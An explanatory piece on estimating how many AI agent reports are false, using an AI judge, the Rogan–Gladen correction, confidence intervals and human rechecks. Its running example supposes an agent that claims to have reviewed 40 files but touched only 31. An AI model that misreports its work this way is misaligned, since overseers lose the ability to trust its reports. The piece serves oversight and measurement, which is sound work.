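A company that wants to know how many of last month's 1,000 agent reports were false should estimate the share of false reports rather than average the reports' verification factors. Suppose an agent claimed to have reviewed 40 files but touched only 31, which gives a verification factor of 31/40, or 0.78. If 28% of reports had that factor and the rest were accurate, the average would be 0.94. This is well above Gavi's old pass mark of 0.80 and would hide the false reports.

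It draws 200 reports at random and gives them to an AI judge with the traces. The judge flags 52, or 26%. Earlier tests showed that it catches 80% of false reports (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of true ones (its specificity). The flags therefore come from two sources:

share flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges:

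true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.26 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.21 ÷ 0.75, or 28%. The expected numbers behind that estimate are:

| | False reports | True reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 45 | 7 | 52 |
| Judge clears | 11 | 137 | 148 |
| Total | 56 | 144 | 200 |

The correction is small because the 11 missed reports and the seven false alarms nearly cancel out. The correction was also small in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for agents. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and a correction based on 200 add-ons checked by hand raised the estimate to 26.5%.

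Sampling 200 reports gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the true rate is probably between 20% and 36%. The judge's error rates are also uncertain, and if the company measured them on 100 false and 100 true reports, the interval widens to about 18–38%. Running the judge on all 1,000 reports would remove most of the sampling error and reduce the margin to between five and six points. Reducing it further would require more human-checked examples. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a discouragingly wide interval, from about −15 to +20 points, for a corrected difference between two test conditions.

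The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate as in the earlier tests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models requires this assumption. If a new version of the agent writes more persuasively and the judge catches only 60% of its false reports, the same 26% flagged would mean a true rate of 38%. The paper also warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the judge is poor. With a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 50%, the divisor is 0.05, so a one-point change in the share flagged moves the estimate by 20 points.

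A larger share of flags are wrong when false reports are rare. If only 2% of reports were false, this judge would flag 6.5% of all reports, and three-quarters of those flags would be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when 0.1% of content violates policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

Before acting on any single report, people should recheck the 52 where the judge disputes the agent's account. They can expect to find about 45 of them false and clear the other seven. If they stopped there, the company would report a rate of 45 in 200, or 22.5%, which leaves out the false reports that the judge had cleared.

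The reviewers should therefore also check a random quarter of the 148 cleared reports, or 37. If three of these are false, each represents four cleared reports, and the estimate becomes 45 + 12 = 57 false reports in 200, or 28.5%. This estimate does not depend on the judge's earlier error rates, but one more or one fewer false report among the 37 would change it by two percentage points. At 15 minutes each, the 89 rechecks would take about 22 hours. Having a second person independently review some of them would show whether the reviewers agree on what makes a report false.
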